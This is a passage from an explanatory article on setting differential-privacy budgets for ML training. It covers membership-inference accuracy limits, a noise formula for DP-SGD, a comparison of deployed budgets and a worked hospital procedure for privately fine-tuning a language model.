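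They advise against setting a target for the attacker's overall accuracy. Compared with the usual method, limiting accuracy to 75% could allow a TPR about 30 points higher at 10% FPR for some algorithms, though the increase would be smaller for Gaussian noise. An algorithm that occasionally publishes a record in full could also meet a TPR target, so they recommend a strict δ for any algorithm that can fail in this way, which DP-SGD cannot.

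With this method, the developer still has to choose the target. Kulynych and colleagues don't know, for example, whether data-protection law would accept the 5% error rate customary in science.

### A formula for the noise multiplier

For one version of DP-SGD, a developer can calculate the noise by hand. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, prove that when members and non-members are equally likely,

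$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{(1 + v)^E - 1}}{4}, \qquad \text{with } v = \frac{e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1}{M} .$$

M is the number of steps per epoch (one pass over the data), and E is the number of epochs. In each epoch, the algorithm independently assigns each record to one randomly chosen step, so batch sizes vary. The formula doesn't cover Poisson sampling or ordinary shuffling into equal batches.

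The derivation uses the likelihood ratio that the best attacker would compute. If the attacker knew which step held the target, the ratio's variance when the target is absent would be $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$. The attacker doesn't know the step and must average over M possibilities, which divides the variance by M and gives v. Each pass uses a fresh random assignment, so the total variance over E passes is $(1+v)^E - 1$. A ratio that varies little gives the attacker little evidence, and a standard inequality converts the total variance into the accuracy limit.

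With σ = 1, M = 100 and E = 10, v is 1.718/100 = 0.0172. Raising 1.0172 to the tenth power and subtracting 1 gives 0.186. The square root of 0.186 is 0.431, so the limit is 0.5 + 0.431/4, or about 61%. Lowering the limit to 55% requires σ = 1.74.

Ertan and van Dijk tested the 55% limit with attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the best attack was 51.3% accurate. On a simple linear model where they could work out the optimal attack, they measured an accuracy of 53.3%. The formula somewhat overestimates the noise required, and a slower exact calculation gave values 13% to 20% lower in their main experiments.

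An accuracy limit only weakly constrains confident identifications. On its own, the 61% limit would allow a true-positive rate of 22.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. A Gaussian approximation for the same run gives about 2.8%, but it isn't a guarantee, so the developer still needs a numerical accountant to check low false-positive rates.

### What deployed budgets cover

Cyffers argues that people wrongly blame DP for the difficulty of choosing ε. Any sound method requires judging how likely a harm is and how much it matters, which depends on who receives the information and on what terms. Cyffers considers the order of magnitude of ε and what the guarantee covers more important than the exact value.

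The point about coverage is convincing, but the order of magnitude of ε is not precise enough for choosing small budgets, where the difference between ε = 1 and ε = 8 matters a great deal.

These three deployments protect very different things:

| Deployment | Budget | Privacy unit |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| 2020 US census, state-level data | ε = 10.6, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | One person's record |
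| Apple's first deployment | ε = 16 per day | One day of a user's data |

The VaultGemma budget comes from Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page, and the sequence length from Build Fast with AI's *VaultGemma*. Judged by ε alone, VaultGemma looks about five times as strict as the census. If its training behaves like Gaussian noise, μ is about 0.33 per sequence, which limits the TPR at 1% FPR to 2.3%. For a person whose details appear in five sequences, μ is about 1.7 and the limit is 25%. The census budget protects that person better, because the 52-point maximum for the census data corresponds to a μ of about 1.4 and a limit of 18%.

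When a privacy budget renews each day, the total grows over time. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 each day, which by simple addition comes to 112 after a week.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) also covers more than ε. It arranges the factors that an organisation should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST says the guidelines should help organisations assess vendors' promises, such as a claim that software makes re-identification impossible. A buyer should distrust that claim, because a useful budget reduces the chance of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it.

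### A procedure, applied to hospital notes

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes about 20,000 patients. It wants to fine-tune a public language model on them to write discharge summaries, then give the weights to other hospitals. It could set and check its privacy budget as follows.

1. **List the harms and the attackers.** An attacker might learn that someone was a patient, infer a diagnosis or make the model copy out a note. The hospital can't recall the weights, so it should plan for attacks that don't exist yet. It should also list what DP won't cover, such as what a new summary reveals about the patient it describes.

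2. **Choose the privacy unit.** Patients have five notes each on average, so a guarantee per note would be too weak. The hospital combines each patient's gradients into one update before clipping, and removes duplicated text. A hereditary illness that appears in several relatives' notes will still have weaker protection.

3. **Set the attack limit before training.** The hospital decides that the model may raise an attacker's chance of a correct guess by at most 20 percentage points, whatever the starting chance. This limits membership inference to 60% accuracy. For Gaussian noise it means a μ of about 0.51, or an ε of about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospital also caps the TPR at 5% for an FPR of 1%, to limit confident identifications.

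4. **Calculate the noise for the real training loop.** With 10 passes of 100 steps and random allocation, each step uses about 200 patients, and the formula of Ertan and van Dijk gives σ ≈ 1.05 for the 60% limit. A numerical accountant then checks the TPR cap and supplies the ε to publish. The hospital tunes the learning rate on public notes, because tuning on its own patients would use up part of the budget.

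5. **Train the model and check that it is useful.** If the summaries are poor, Cyffers recommends first checking whether the accounting is tight, then looking for a better algorithm. The hospital could also add patients or train fewer weights. If nothing works, it can reconsider the limit openly, as a decision about how much risk patients should bear. It shouldn't raise the limit because attacks have failed.

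6. **Audit the code in a rehearsal run.** The hospital writes notes for 500 invented patients and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one. A perfect attack in a basic one-run audit could certify an ε of about 5.1, enough to expose a serious error when the stated value is about 2. If the audit's lower bound exceeds the stated ε, the hospital stops and looks for the mistake. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library that can compute audit measures at every training step.

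7. **Attack the model that will leave the hospital.** The tests should concentrate on patients with rare diseases or unusual histories, and should include prompts that try to extract names and diagnoses. If the model reveals a patient's details, the hospital withholds it and retrains with a lower learning rate or more noise. If the tests find nothing, the budget stays where it is.

8. **Publish the terms and keep a running total.** The hospital reports ε, δ, the trade-off curve, the privacy unit, the sampling method and the smallest leak that its tests could have detected. It also counts later releases. If it retrains every year on the same patients with the same noise, five models together raise the limit on an attacker's accuracy from 60% to about 71%. A hospital that wants to stay at 60% for all five has to use more noise from the first year.
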